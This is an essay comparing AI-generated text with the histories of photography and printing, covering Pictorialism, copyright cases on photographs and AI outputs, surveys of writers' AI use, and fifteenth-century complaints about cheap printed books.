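From about 1885 an international movement called Pictorialism tried to win recognition for photography as an art by making photographs that looked like paintings and drawings. Its members posed their sitters as in old paintings, softened the focus and worked on their prints by hand. In the gum bichromate process, one of their favourites, the photographer coated paper with gum, pigment and a chemical that made the mixture harden in light, and could then brush or rub the areas that were still soft. Every print came out a little different, and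 some viewers mistook them for drawings. The movement grew partly in reaction to the Kodak, a hand-held camera that George Eastman began selling in 1888. Owners pressed the button and sent the whole camera back to the factory for developing. Now that amateurs could easily take photographs, photographers with artistic ambitions needed to show that theirs were different.

Painters were slow to welcome photographers. Gertrude Käsebier, later a leading American Pictorialist, trained as a painter in Brooklyn. According to Rollins College, her teachers were dismayed when she took up photography, because they thought it suitable only for capturing the world as it was.

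In 1910 the Albright Gallery in Buffalo, New York, held a large exhibition organised by Alfred Stieglitz, the movement's American leader, and bought fifteen photographs. Hertzmann calls it the first photography exhibition at an American art museum. By then Stieglitz had lost patience with the style. "Claims of art won't do," he wrote, and asked photographers simply to make perfect photographs. Paul Strand in New York, and later Ansel Adams and Edward Weston in California, made sharp pictures with no brushwork. Gernsheim, a photographer and collector, thought that imitating fine art had produced "a great deal of trash". He judged photographs by choices specific to the camera, such as the viewpoint, the moment and what to leave out of focus. The Museum of Modern Art in New York founded its department of photography in 1940, 101 years after Daguerre made his process public.

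Collectors took longer still to accept photography as an art. A photographer can usually print a negative as often as he likes, so photographers and dealers made prints rare by agreeing to limit their number. In 1975 Adams announced that he would take no more orders for prints after the end of the year. French tax rules now treat a photograph as a work of art only if the photographer made or supervised the print, signed it, and numbered it in an edition of no more than thirty. Someone who wanted to sell numbered copies of a text file would have to persuade buyers to care about the number.

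If AI-generated text follows the same course, novels that try to pass for human novels belong to its Pictorialist phase. Hertzmann finds much Pictorialist work rather affected today. But it helped get photography into museums, so imitation may be a useful stage even if later generations don't admire the results.

### Painting after the camera

Hertzmann also argues that photography renewed painting. By the mid-nineteenth century, painters such as John Everett Millais could depict the world with great accuracy, but there seemed less point in doing so once a machine could too. Hertzmann quotes James McNeill Whistler, who wrote that if imitation were enough "the king of artists would be the photographer", and a letter in which Vincent van Gogh told his brother that a perfect reflection of reality would not be a picture, "no more than a photograph". He concludes that photography was probably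 one of the main catalysts of modern art.

These quotations show that painters used photography as an example of what they did not want to do, but not that it changed their minds. The dates fit that second claim only loosely. Millais painted his *Ophelia* more than a decade after Daguerre's announcement, and Gernsheim thinks that competition with the camera at first made painting more naturalistic. Turner was already dissolving ships into mist and spray in the 1830s. Most nineteenth-century photographs also lacked colour, which was a large part of what the Impressionists were after. Painters had other models to learn from too. In *Seven Arguments about AI Images and Generative Media*, Manovich (2026) mentions the Japanese prints that influenced van Gogh, the African sculpture that influenced Picasso and the Russian icons that influenced Malevich.

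Portrait buyers seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *Modern Miniatures*, a 1918 article in the art magazine *The Studio*, complains that photographs had taught the public to look for what earlier portraitists had tried to avoid. Painters who depended on commissions therefore had a reason to make their portraits more photographic. Photography probably hastened the turn from realism, partly by taking away many painters' steady work painting likenesses, but the turn would probably have happened without it. The equivalent hope for writers is that language models will push them towards kinds of writing that models do badly, but so far the models have improved too quickly for anyone to be confident about what those are.

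Photography is recognized as an art, but photographs have not reached the same prices as paintings. In May 2022 Christie's sold a print of Man Ray's *Le Violon d'Ingres*, which shows a woman's back with the sound holes of a violin drawn on it, for $12.4 million, then a record for a photograph at auction. Five days earlier it had sold Andy Warhol's *Shot Sage Blue Marilyn* for $195 million, and Leonardo's *Salvator Mundi* had reached $450 million in 2017. Auction records cover only a few works and are a poor guide to what most painters or photographers earn. Still, Warhol made his picture by silkscreen from a film studio's publicity photograph, so buyers seem to pay at least as much for the fact that a work counts as a painting as for what the painter did by hand.

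### The author behind the camera

Photographers won legal protection long before most museums took them seriously. In France, the studio of Mayer and Pierson sued over the sale of retouched copies of its celebrity portraits. According to Rosson, the court rejected the claim in early 1862 because it considered photography little more than a chemical process for fixing the image of objects by machine. The studio appealed, called its pictures "photographic drawings", stressed what the photographer did in the darkroom, and won that April. Ingres and other prominent painters signed a protest against treating photography as an art. Rosson thinks money sped up the decision, since studios needed to own what they sold.

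In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could extend copyright to photographs. The Constitution lets Congress protect the "writings" of "authors", and Congress had added photographs to the copyright law in 1865. Napoleon Sarony, a fashionable New York photographer, had taken a portrait of Oscar Wilde during Wilde's 1882 lecture tour, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company had printed 85,000 copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph merely reproduces an object's features by mechanical means, and so is neither a writing nor the work of an author.

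Justice Samuel Miller, writing for a unanimous Court, reasoned that "writings" had never meant only books, since the first Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790. The word covered any form in which an author gives visible expression to the ideas in his mind. Miller defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted. Miller concluded that the picture came from Sarony's own mental conception and that Sarony was its author.

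Miller conceded that the company's argument might be true of an ordinary photograph, but said the Court was not deciding that question. Later judges extended protection so far that American copyright now covers almost any holiday snapshot. In 1921, for example, Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York, wrote that no photograph, however simple, is free of its maker's personal influence.

In Sarony's case, the author was the person who arranged the scene, though an assistant usually operated the camera. People who write prompts for AI models see themselves in much the same position.

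### Why a prompt is not a pose

The U.S. Copyright Office considered that comparison in its January 2025 report and decided that prompts alone are not enough to make the user an author. Like the Supreme Court, it accepted that an author may use a machine, and it looked for the person from whom the expression originates. Sarony's choices are visible in the portrait because the lens recorded what he had put in front of it. The Office reached a different conclusion about prompts because someone who types one describes a result, and the model fills in everything the description leaves open.

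The Office illustrates this with an elaborate prompt for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image generator followed some instructions and ignored others. The prompt did not mention the cat's colouring, pose or expression, or the human hand holding the newspaper. The Office treats most prompts as instructions that convey ideas, and copyright does not protect ideas, only the way someone expresses them.

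Revising a prompt many times does not make the user an author, in the Office's view. Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He told the Office that he had revised his prompts at least 624 times, but it refused to register the picture unless he disclaimed the parts Midjourney had generated. In its report, the Office compares repeated prompting to rolling the dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. It does not count choosing the best result as authorship either. Sarony also made a series of Wilde portraits, but he arranged each one before the assistant opened the shutter.

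One objection is that the law does not require this much of photographers. A tourist who photographs a waterfall with her phone controls very little of the picture but still holds the copyright. One reply is that her copyright covers only her framing and timing, so anyone else may photograph the waterfall from the same spot. This only partly answers the objection, because the Office could have offered Allen a similarly narrow right in whatever he contributed. A Beijing court took roughly that approach in 2023, when it protected a picture of a young woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It found that his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgment.

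The American reasoning is more convincing for text than for pictures, because copyright in a novel most clearly protects the wording, and a person who asks a model for a chapter leaves the wording to the model. But she may contribute other things. The Copyright Office says that when people put their own expressive work into a system and it remains perceptible in the output, they keep their rights in that part. A novelist who writes a detailed outline with developed characters should therefore be able to stop others from copying those characters, even if a model worded the scenes. She could also protect her selection and arrangement of the material. In 2024 the Office registered a novel that Elisa Shupe had produced with ChatGPT, and the registration covered her "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text but not the sentences themselves.

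The courts have so far decided a simpler question, whether a program can be an author. Stephen Thaler had named his program as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be human, because the rest of the Copyright Act assumes one. The Act measures protection by the author's lifetime, provides for the author's widow or widower, and requires a signature to transfer the rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. The appeals court added that people may use AI and still be authors, but it would not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author himself, because he had given it up earlier in the case. Allen made that argument about his own work when he sued the Copyright Office in Colorado in 2024.

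Photography's history suggests that legal protection can affect whether a practice becomes an art, since studios had a business they could legally defend for decades before museums took an interest. People who publish AI-generated novels have much less protection, because a rival may reprint the sentences. They would do better with work that is of little use to a rival who copies it.

### What an art of AI text might contain

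Hertzmann has pointed out a weakness in the comparison. In *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, a conversation with Peter Bauman (2026), he said that photography replaced many painters but people could always tell a photograph from a painting, whereas they often cannot tell whether a person or an AI model made a picture or a text. He slightly overstates the old difference, since viewers took some gum prints for drawings and buyers accepted coloured photographs in place of miniatures, but in general he is right. Two pages of prose look alike whoever wrote them, so AI-generated text is unlikely to become a separate art because of how it looks, and would have to do something that a printed book cannot.

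Machine-made writing can keep changing. The French writer Raymond Queneau tried this on paper in 1961, with a book of ten sonnets cut into strips so that readers could choose each line from any of the ten. With ten choices for each of fourteen lines, the 140 lines he wrote can form a hundred trillion poems. With a language model, nobody has to write the lines in advance. In 2025 the Museum of Modern Art showed *A Living Poem* by the American poet Sasha Stiles, which used a language model and her own earlier writing to rewrite itself about every hour on a large screen.

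A model can also write a story for one reader, such as a bedtime story about a child's lost rabbit or a detective story set on the reader's own street, at a cost no publisher could match. The reader would enjoy it but have nobody to discuss it with, and books get part of their prestige from being discussed. This kind of writing may become very common without many people calling it an art.

Interactive works have had advocates the longest. In *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997), the American scholar Janet Murray argued that computers would support a new kind of storytelling, in which the audience takes part and the author writes the rules by which the story responds. Her early example was *Eliza*, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Eastlake's phrase for the photograph, "neither letter, message, nor picture", fits this kind of exchange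 well.

The Canadian novelist Stephen Marche has made the most direct case for AI as a literary medium. He produced a short murder mystery, *Death of an Author* (2023), by prompting three AI programs, and estimated that they generated 95 percent of the text. He compares the writer's role to that of a hip-hop producer, who makes new music by choosing and reworking recordings. A *New York Times* critic called the result "halfway readable". The book is a conventional whodunit, so by Hertzmann's pattern it still imitates the older medium.

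"Ghosts" (2021), by the American writer Vauhini Vara, looks more like the start of a separate art, because it would lose its point if a person had written all of it. Vara asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to complete a piece about her sister's death, and published nine versions. She wrote more of the story herself in each one, so the reader can see the program's invented details give way to what happened.

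Some critics doubt that the medium has much to offer beyond such experiments. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2024 that art comes from making a great many choices, and that someone who types a short prompt makes very few. He allowed an exception for the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at an exhibition of twenty. Manovich, in *A Medium That Thinks*, is more sympathetic, but he finds that image generators tend to return to familiar results, and that artists who want something strange have to work against this tendency. His evidence comes from pictures, but short stories written by chatbots may have the same problem. He also asks what new kinds of art AI makes possible, then wonders whether this is the wrong question, since people have always designed computers to simulate existing media.

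If an art of answering text does develop, its recognised makers will probably be the people who design the worlds and characters, because no two readers will see the same sentences. Weak copyright would also hurt them less than it hurts Marche, since a pirate who copied one reader's conversation would have little to sell. Tabletop role-playing games already work this way with a human storyteller. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, first published in 1974, one player makes up the story aloud in response to what the others decide to do, and *AI Dungeon* gave that job to a language model in 2019. Players know the names of the designers who wrote the rules and settings, but nobody writes down most of what the players say, and literary critics have seldom taken notice.

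## The view that the difference stops mattering

People take most photographs for purposes other than art, such as passports, insurance claims and family albums, and viewers give little thought to the camera. Some people expect AI-generated text to become ordinary in the same way. They agree with Hertzmann that makers begin by imitating the older medium, but expect the new method to become the usual one, until nobody asks how a text was made.

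Early printing fits this description closely, and the typewriter and the word processor fit it fairly well. The last step is doubtful, because people stop asking how a text was made when the answer makes no difference to them, and for some kinds of writing the answer does matter.

### Printed books that scribes finished

Readers in the 1450s found their place in a book largely by colour, with red headings and large coloured initials marking where chapters began, as indents and white space do now. Gutenberg's team tried printing the red text in their Bible, which meant putting each sheet through the press twice, but gave up after a handful of pages and left blank spaces instead. According to Ransom Center Magazine's *Printing manuscripts* (2018), a new copy was not ready to read until its owner had found a scribe to fill in the spaces, so every Gutenberg Bible is partly a manuscript.

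Johann Fust, Gutenberg's business partner, sued him in 1455 and set up a rival shop with Peter Schoeffer, one of Gutenberg's former employees. They printed the red headings and two-coloured capitals of their 1457 Psalter on the press, and boasted at the end of the book that they had made it "without any driving of the pen". This was not quite true, because scribes still had to write in the music. Few printers adopted this elaborate process, and hand-finishing went on for decades.

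Printing made a lot of work for painters. The first press in Venice opened in 1469, and printers there gave their books the wide margins and indented lines of contemporary manuscripts so that artists could add capitals and borders. Armstrong's *The Decoration and Illustration of Venetian Incunabula* (2020) records 881 surviving copies printed there between 1469 and 1474 that illuminators decorated with gold, paint or drawings. If half the decorated copies have been lost or overlooked, the original total was over 1,700, and she concludes that many professional illuminators must have come to Venice for the work. They were often the same artists who decorated manuscripts, according to Cambridge University Library's *A beautiful illumination, as antient at least as the book itself*.

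Like scribes, illuminators were busier at first because of printing, but many later lost their work to it. Printers began to produce more copies of each edition, and illuminators painted a smaller share of them. By the 1490s some illuminators were designing woodcuts, which the printer could put into every copy.

Many buyers also found they could do without the colour. The design magazine Eye describes an edition by the printer Günther Zainer in which each chapter starts on a new line, with a long gap between its name and its number, so that readers could find their way without red ink. Zainer still left spaces for red headings, but in most surviving copies nobody filled them. Within about fifty years of Gutenberg's Bible, most readers expected even a large, expensive book to be black and white.

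Parchment went out of ordinary use even faster. Needham counts the surviving copies of three Schoeffer editions of Justinian's *Institutes*, a Roman law textbook. All 32 copies from 1468 appear to be on parchment, while 30 of the 34 from 1472 and all 63 from 1476 are on paper. Printers in Strasbourg were by then selling similar books on paper alone, and customers seem to have been content with them. Printers kept parchment for special copies. Nicolas Jenson printed Plutarch's *Lives* on both materials in 1478, and FutureLearn's *Between manuscript and print* describes a lavishly painted parchment copy that he probably made for the Agostini, a family of Venetian bankers. The paper copies were plainer and cheaper.

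One scribe moved back and forth between copying and printing. Barker's *Pindar and Theocritus in the 16th Century* describes how Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan, earned his living in Venice by copying Greek texts and then learned to engrave letters on steel punches, the first step in making type. Edward Worth Library's *The Etymologicum Magnum of 1499* (2012) reports that he modelled his Greek type on his own handwriting. He and a partner spent six years on a huge Byzantine dictionary, which came out in 1499, but their press had closed by 1501. Callierges went to Padua and worked as a scribe again, and by 1509 he was back in Venice, printing. He was too gifted to be typical, but he seems to have treated copying and printing as much the same job.

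### How print came to look official

Printed documents could look more authoritative than handwritten ones almost from the start. In 1454 and 1455 the Mainz printers produced indulgences, certificates in which the Church remitted punishment for sins. Needham says the printed ones were neater and more elegant than any surviving handwritten example of the same indulgence. Within months of the first printed version, scribes had hurriedly copied some of those handwritten examples from the printed forms.

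An indulgence's value depended on the Church's word, and identical, tidy copies suited a large institution. Over the next two centuries, governments and churches printed more and more of their laws, proclamations and prayer books, and a handwritten text increasingly looked like a draft.

Historians disagree about why readers came to trust print. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), emphasised that the press could keep a text the same across copies, so that scholars in different cities could cite and correct the same page. Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated or unreliable, and that readers learned to trust them because printers, booksellers and guilds worked to make them trustworthy. Johns's account seems to me more convincing for the first century or so of print. If he is right, print did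 not become authoritative just by becoming common.

The American journalist and media theorist Jeff Jarvis also thinks that trust came slowly. In an interview about his book *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he says that people distrusted print at first because anybody could print a pamphlet and its provenance was unclear, so they relied more on people they knew. His main argument is that "when the technology gets boring, it gets important," because people then accept it and no longer see it as technology. He thinks print reached that point around 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg, and points to Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's novel, the newspaper and the market for printed plays.

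Jarvis is persuasive about the press. Few people who bought *Don Quixote* in 1605 can have cared how the printer had inked it. But Montaigne makes it hard to extend the argument from the machine to the author, who still interested readers after the press had become boring. He told his readers that he was himself the subject of his book, and his essays would make little sense without a particular man doing the thinking. By then printed books also usually had title pages, which the earliest had lacked, so a buyer could see who had written them.

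### Typewriters and word processors

The typewriter went through similar stages. In 1874 Remington began selling one that typed only in capitals, and some later machines had script letters that imitated handwriting. Some people took offence at typed letters because they looked like printed circulars. Offices adopted the machine anyway, and publishers came to expect typescripts. But well into the twentieth century, etiquette writers insisted on handwritten letters of condolence.

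The word processor is a better precedent for AI, because it changed how people composed as well as how the page looked. Matthew Kirschenbaum's history *Track Changes* (2016) identifies Len Deighton's *Bomber* (1970) as probably the first novel written on one. Deighton's assistant, Ellenor Handley, typed it on an IBM machine that stored the text on magnetic tape. In the 1980s Gore Vidal complained that word processors were erasing literature. Manufacturers at the time sold "letter quality" printers whose pages looked typewritten. Hardly any reader now knows or cares what software a novelist uses.

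But a writer with a word processor still had to think of the sentences. That has become less true since Microsoft and Google built language models into their word processors, which now offer to finish a sentence or rewrite a paragraph. Many writers will start using AI without deciding to, because it was added to the program they already used.

### How many writers use AI

AI is already an ordinary tool for many working writers. Statista's *Ways book authors' are using artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States* reports that 23 percent of more than 1,700 authors surveyed in 2023 used it, and fewer than a tenth of those had it generate text. In April 2025 BookBub, a company that promotes ebooks, surveyed 1,229 authors, most of them self-published. According to its report, *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, 45 percent used generative AI, 48 percent did not and had no plans to, and 7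 percent did not but might later. Of those who used it, 81 percent did so for research, and many also used it for marketing and plotting.

Traditionally published novelists seem more reluctant. In early 2025, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 British novelists, nine-tenths of whom had traditional publishers. A third of those surveyed used AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, about 20 percent of the novelists used it to look up general information and about 8 percent to edit text they had written. Ninety-seven percent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

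The most detailed figures come from *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, which the agency Gotham Ghostwriters published in November 2025. It found that 61 percent of 1,190 writing professionals used AI at least sometimes, as did 42 percent of 291 fiction authors. Among the professionals, the rate ranged from 84 percent for people who write "thought leadership" for executives to 33 percent for copy editors, with journalists at 44 percent.

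The agency emphasises that only 7 percent had published AI-generated text, and Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) repeats the figure. It covers only text published without significant editing. Another 63 percent of the AI users, or nearly four in ten of all the professionals, had a model generate text that they then edited. Much of this text would still count as AI-generated under Amazon's rules. Some of it may never have been published, but 7 percent is still much too low an estimate of how many professionals let a model word things for them.

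None of these surveys used a random sample of writers, and differences in who answered could explain much of the apparent rise from 23 to 61 percent. The polling company YouGov has better evidence of a trend, although it covers the American public. Its *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share who never use AI to write fell from 60 to 51 percent in about a year, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12 to 17 percent. Books are changing faster. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran a detection program on a sample of Amazon ebooks and estimated that more than half of those released in 2025 contained AI-generated text.

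People who use AI more also seem less concerned about the question. Among Gotham's professionals, 97 percent of non-users thought that AI-generated content should always carry a label, against 55 percent of the heaviest users. For content produced with AI's help, the figures were 91 and 25 percent. If using AI changes people's attitudes, this is what the forecast predicts. But people who object to AI are also less likely to take it up, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

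Even writers who avoid AI may find it hard to keep it away from their books. Friedman (2026) writes in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that every major publisher uses AI in its normal operations, though not necessarily in editing or design. Friedman also expects it to become difficult to find agents or editors who do not use AI at all.

Readers still want to know whether AI was used to write a book. RA for All's *Understanding How Our Readers Feel About AI* (2026) describes an October survey by the research firm Book Insights in which 85 percent of American book buyers said a book should disclose any use of AI in writing it. Younger and older buyers differed sharply in how comfortable they were with AI, but about equally many wanted disclosure. If the question were losing importance from one generation to the next, younger buyers should care less about it. The 85 percent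 probably overstates how many buyers would check a label, because people often tell pollsters they want information they would never look at, but this doesn't explain the lack of an age gap as easily.

Writers know that readers still ask whether they used AI. Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026) describes one who faced such a backlash that she issued a statement insisting she had used it only for research. In BookBub's survey, 74 percent of the authors who used AI did not tell their readers. Some had used it only for tasks like scheduling, and one thought readers no more needed to know about it than about a grammar checker. Still, Fust and Schoeffer advertised their new method on the last page of the book, while most authors who use AI prefer not to mention it, so its use is not yet unremarkable.

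### One novel, four stages

Suppose a novelist writes an 80,000-word detective story and uses AI at every stage. She first describes her detective and setting to a model and asks for ten plots. She picks one, changes the murderer and writes her own outline. None of the model's words will appear in the book, so by the usual definition the novel is so far only AI-assisted. But the idea that the victim had posted the threatening letters to himself came from the model, and it may be what readers like best.

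She then drafts 60,000 words herself and has the model write the remaining 20,000 from her notes. These are scenes she finds tedious, such as police interviews and car journeys. She rewrites them until only about 8,000 of the model's words are left, but she must still declare the scenes to Amazon as AI-generated.

When editing, she pastes her own chapters into the model and asks it to tighten them. She reads every suggestion and accepts most, which changes about 10,000 of her 60,000 words. She does not have to declare these changes to Amazon. The chapters she counts as her own now contain more of the model's words than the scenes she has to declare do.

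Finally, the model proofreads the whole book and corrects commas and a misspelt street name. Few people would mind, although opinion is not settled. YouGov's *What do the public think of AI-written articles* (2026) asked 2,014 British adults about journalism, and 49 percent wanted publications to disclose the use of AI for proofreading, compared with 60 percent for generating ideas and 71 percent for writing summaries.

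When a novel is written partly with AI, a reader who asks whether AI wrote it cannot get a useful yes or no. Any scheme for labelling books has to draw a line somewhere, and some books on either side of it will be nearly alike. As more writers work this way, the distinction may become too blurred to be worth keeping. I think this is a stronger reason to expect the question to fade than anything in the history of printing.

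Even if the boundary between human and machine writing is blurred, cases far from it still differ. A novel that someone spent three years writing alone is very different from one that a model produced in an afternoon. Readers could also ask narrower questions that have answers, such as whether a person wrote the first draft.

### What a reader loses by not knowing

Print became ordinary partly because readers lost almost nothing by not knowing how their copy was made. A student reading Cicero's *De officiis* wanted Cicero's argument, and it did not matter whether a scribe or a compositor had put the letters on the page, provided they were correct. The same is true of much AI-generated text. Someone reading a kettle manual or the minutes of a meeting wants correct information, and if a person has checked it, the source of the wording hardly matters. For such texts the forecast is probably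 right, and for many of them it may already have come true.

This view is much less convincing for memoirs, because readers assume that the events happened to the person named on the cover. In 2006 readers learned that James Frey had invented parts of *A Million Little Pieces*, his memoir of addiction, and his publisher offered refunds. Readers objected to the invention, not to the source of the wording. Many celebrities hire ghostwriters, and buyers mostly accept this because the ghostwriter has interviewed the celebrity. A model could do the same job if it kept to what the person told it. But it may fill gaps with plausible inventions, such as the details of a kitchen or a last conversation that never took place, and the reader has no way to tell.

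Criticism depends on the critic having experienced what they review. A restaurant review is worth reading because the critic ate the meal, but a model trained on reviews can produce a convincing one without anyone having gone to the restaurant. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that a freelancer had compiled with AI, and ten of the fifteen books did not exist. Someone who had read the books could not have made that mistake. A model can summarise a real novel's plot well, and readers who only want to know what happens lose nothing. But a recommendation is partly a report that somebody liked the book, which is false if nobody did.

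The value of a love letter depends almost entirely on who chose the words. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Roxane falls in love with the man she believes wrote her letters, and she loses years because she learns only as Cyrano is dying that he wrote them. Printed greeting cards don't contradict this, even though people happily send one another verses by strangers, because everyone can see that the verse is printed and the sender usually adds a line by hand.

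Many people seem to feel some of this even about ordinary messages. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 52 percent of American adults had not used AI to write an email and would not consider it, compared with 39 percent for drafting or proofreading written content. YouGov asked people about sending emails of any kind, and recipients may well mind more.

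## The view that cheap text lowers the value of all writing

The fourth forecast is that AI-generated text will become so plentiful, and so uneven in quality, that readers will pay less for all writing and trust it less, including books that people have written with care. Similarly, someone who suspects that a friend's email came from a language model may read the next one less attentively, even if the friend wrote it.

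Critics of the press made almost the same prediction in the 1470s. They described the faults of cheap print accurately, and some of the damage lasted for centuries. But they gave little weight to people who had never been able to afford a book, and they did not foresee how many ways printers, scholars and governments would devise to sort good books from bad.

### Filippo de Strata's plea to the Doge

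Filippo de Strata was a Dominican friar who copied sermons and biblical commentaries and translated Latin works into Italian at a convent on the Venetian island of Murano. Some time between August 1473 and December 1474, he wrote to Nicolò Marcello, the Doge (head of state) of Venice, and asked him to ban printing. About twenty years later, he attacked printing again in an Italian poem. *The war against printing*, by the historian Alexander Lee in Engelsberg Ideas, begins with de Strata's best-known line, which calls the pen a virgin and the press a whore.

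De Strata argued that people copied manuscripts carefully because manuscripts were scarce and expensive. Printers, in his view, had no reason to correct their mistakes, because they were racing one another to bring out each title and their customers could not judge what they were buying. He complained that cheap books made people who could barely speak Italian feel qualified to teach Latin, and he feared that ignorant readers with an Italian Bible would start to interpret it without a priest. He also thought printers were corrupting morals by selling the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus.

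People who depended on the press shared his low opinion of its products, though he is easier to dismiss than they are. He copied manuscripts himself, accused the printers (many of them German immigrants) of coming to Italy to put scribes out of work, and also wrote an elegy against organ music in church. Gerolamo Squarzafico, who edited texts for Venetian printers, wrote a letter in 1481 complaining about how illiterate printers were, and passed it off as the work of the scholar Francesco Filelfo, who had just died. Giorgio Merula, who also edited classical texts, was unsure whether print would do scholarship more good or harm.

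### Perotti's Pliny and the Bologna Ovid

Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and one of the best Latin scholars of his time, made a more precise complaint about an edition of Pliny the Elder's *Natural History* that two German printers issued in Rome in 1470. Scribes had been garbling this Roman encyclopedia for centuries. The edition's editor, Giovanni Andrea Bussi, bishop of Aleria, had called printing a "holy art" in 1468. Perotti found the text so faulty that he wrote to a friend at the papal court, and he said it would have been better never to print the books then in circulation. He wanted the pope to appoint someone to set rules for printers and have a competent scholar check the pages before printing.

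Monfasani (1988), in *The First Call for Press Censorship*, considers Perotti's the earliest known request for control of the press. Within a decade, the city of Cologne sued to stop a book that challenged its authority, and Pope Sixtus IV allowed the university there to police nearly everything the city's printers did. Those measures concerned politics, morals and religion, whereas Perotti only wanted accurate Latin.

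Perotti's own edition of Pliny came out in 1473. His rival Domizio Calderini accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places and added that four hundred copies were there to prove it. Calderini may have exaggerated, but printing did change how errors spread. A printer's mistake could appear in every copy of an edition, whereas a scribe's mistake affected only one copy and any later copies made from it. Perotti's plan would also have been hard to carry out, because the few scholars who knew enough to check an edition of Pliny disagreed about what he had written.

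The early printed editions of Ovid are the best evidence for de Strata's view. In 1471 a Bologna press issued the first, which Francesco dal Pozzo had edited very badly. A far better one, edited by Bussi, appeared in Rome a few months later, but readers treasured the Bologna text because it was the first, and the Roman edition was soon forgotten. The Greek New Testament had a similar history. Erasmus published a hurried edition in 1516, and later editors reprinted it with small changes. The biblical scholar Bruce Metzger, whom Monfasani quotes, wrote that for four hundred years every attempt to replace it with a more accurate text failed. Cheap, careless text can therefore take the place of good text, particularly if it arrives first.

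Print also made the mistakes easier to find. Angelo Poliziano, the leading Florentine scholar of the next generation, compared old Pliny manuscripts with Perotti's printed edition and recorded their readings, and the Venetian Ermolao Barbaro later published a book of corrections to Pliny. Eisenstein stressed this advantage of identical copies.

### How far prices fell

The most striking figures for the fall in book prices compare different kinds of books. Pulp, a paper maker's magazine, reports that a book of hours sold in Florence in 1457 for ten ducats, or 1,240 soldi, and that similar books cost as little as 4 soldi within a decade or two. Nobody was printing in Italy yet in 1457, so the ten-ducat copy must have been a manuscript, probably a handsome one, and hardly the same object as a 4-soldi prayer book.

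In an article for LSE, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold report that average book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or about nine-tenths in a hundred years. After they adjusted for differences in content, format, illustrations and coloured ink, the fall was 1.7 percent a year, or a little over four-fifths in a century. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) expresses the same data in wages, with the price of 200 pages falling from weeks of pay to much less than a day's. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites a separate estimate that real book prices in the Netherlands fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, or about 1.8 percent a year.

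Dittmar and Seabold also found that when one more printing firm set up in a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent, and they fell further where the newcomer broke a monopoly. Moving books between cities was expensive, so a town's only printer could charge high prices until a rival arrived. Printers who could no longer compete on price then looked for different things to publish. One result was that Protestant ideas spread more in German cities where several printers were competing just before Martin Luther's protest of 1517.

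Cristina Dondi, a historian of early printing at Oxford, does not trust these numbers. In *The 15cBOOKTRADE Project and the Study of Incunabula as Historical Sources* (2020), she criticises economic historians, Dittmar among them, for relying on price and output data that are too few and too poor. Her criticism is a reason to be wary of the exact annual rates. But she does not doubt the direction, and describes millions of books becoming affordable to large parts of society within a generation.

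Estimates of output are just as uncertain. Dondi uses the usual method, multiplying the number of surviving editions by an assumed number of copies of each, and gets more than 14 million copies by 1500. According to CERL's *Incunabula*, this method has produced estimates from eight million to more than twenty million, because nobody knows how many editions have been lost or how many copies printers usually made. AI Impacts calculates that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards, but the medieval figure is based on heavily corrected guesses.

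This abundance did ruin many printers. Kostylo's *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* (2008) reports that a Venetian shop spent between 450 and 500 ducats on paper and labour to print 930 copies of a Bible in 1478. That was only about half a ducat a copy, but the printer had to spend the full sum, roughly what a typesetter earned in eight or nine years, before he sold anything. Many firms printed the same Latin and Greek classics, pirates copied their editions, and by 1473 people were complaining that Venice was flooded with books. In 1484 Ercole Busca, a printer in Padua, killed himself over his debts. Of the hundred or so printing houses that had worked in Venice by 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade.

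### Shorter books for poorer readers

The main reply to de Strata is that printers made different kinds of books, not only worse copies of the ones scribes had made. Qiyi Charlotte Zhao, an economic historian at Stanford University, makes this argument in *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450–1550* (2025), using data on individual books and printing firms that show what each firm chose to publish as well as the average price of books. She finds that printing changed the product. A printer needed hundreds of buyers for each text, and most towns did not have hundreds of rich scholars, so it was profitable to publish shorter and simpler books for poorer and less educated people.

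She also finds that printers mostly avoided competing directly. Each had reason to issue something the others did not have and to sell it in many towns, which gave readers a wider choice of information and opinion. Zhao thinks that the press helped Europe's economy less by making medieval books cheaper than by offering ordinary people simple books that made it worth learning to read. Copying such books by hand could not have been profitable.

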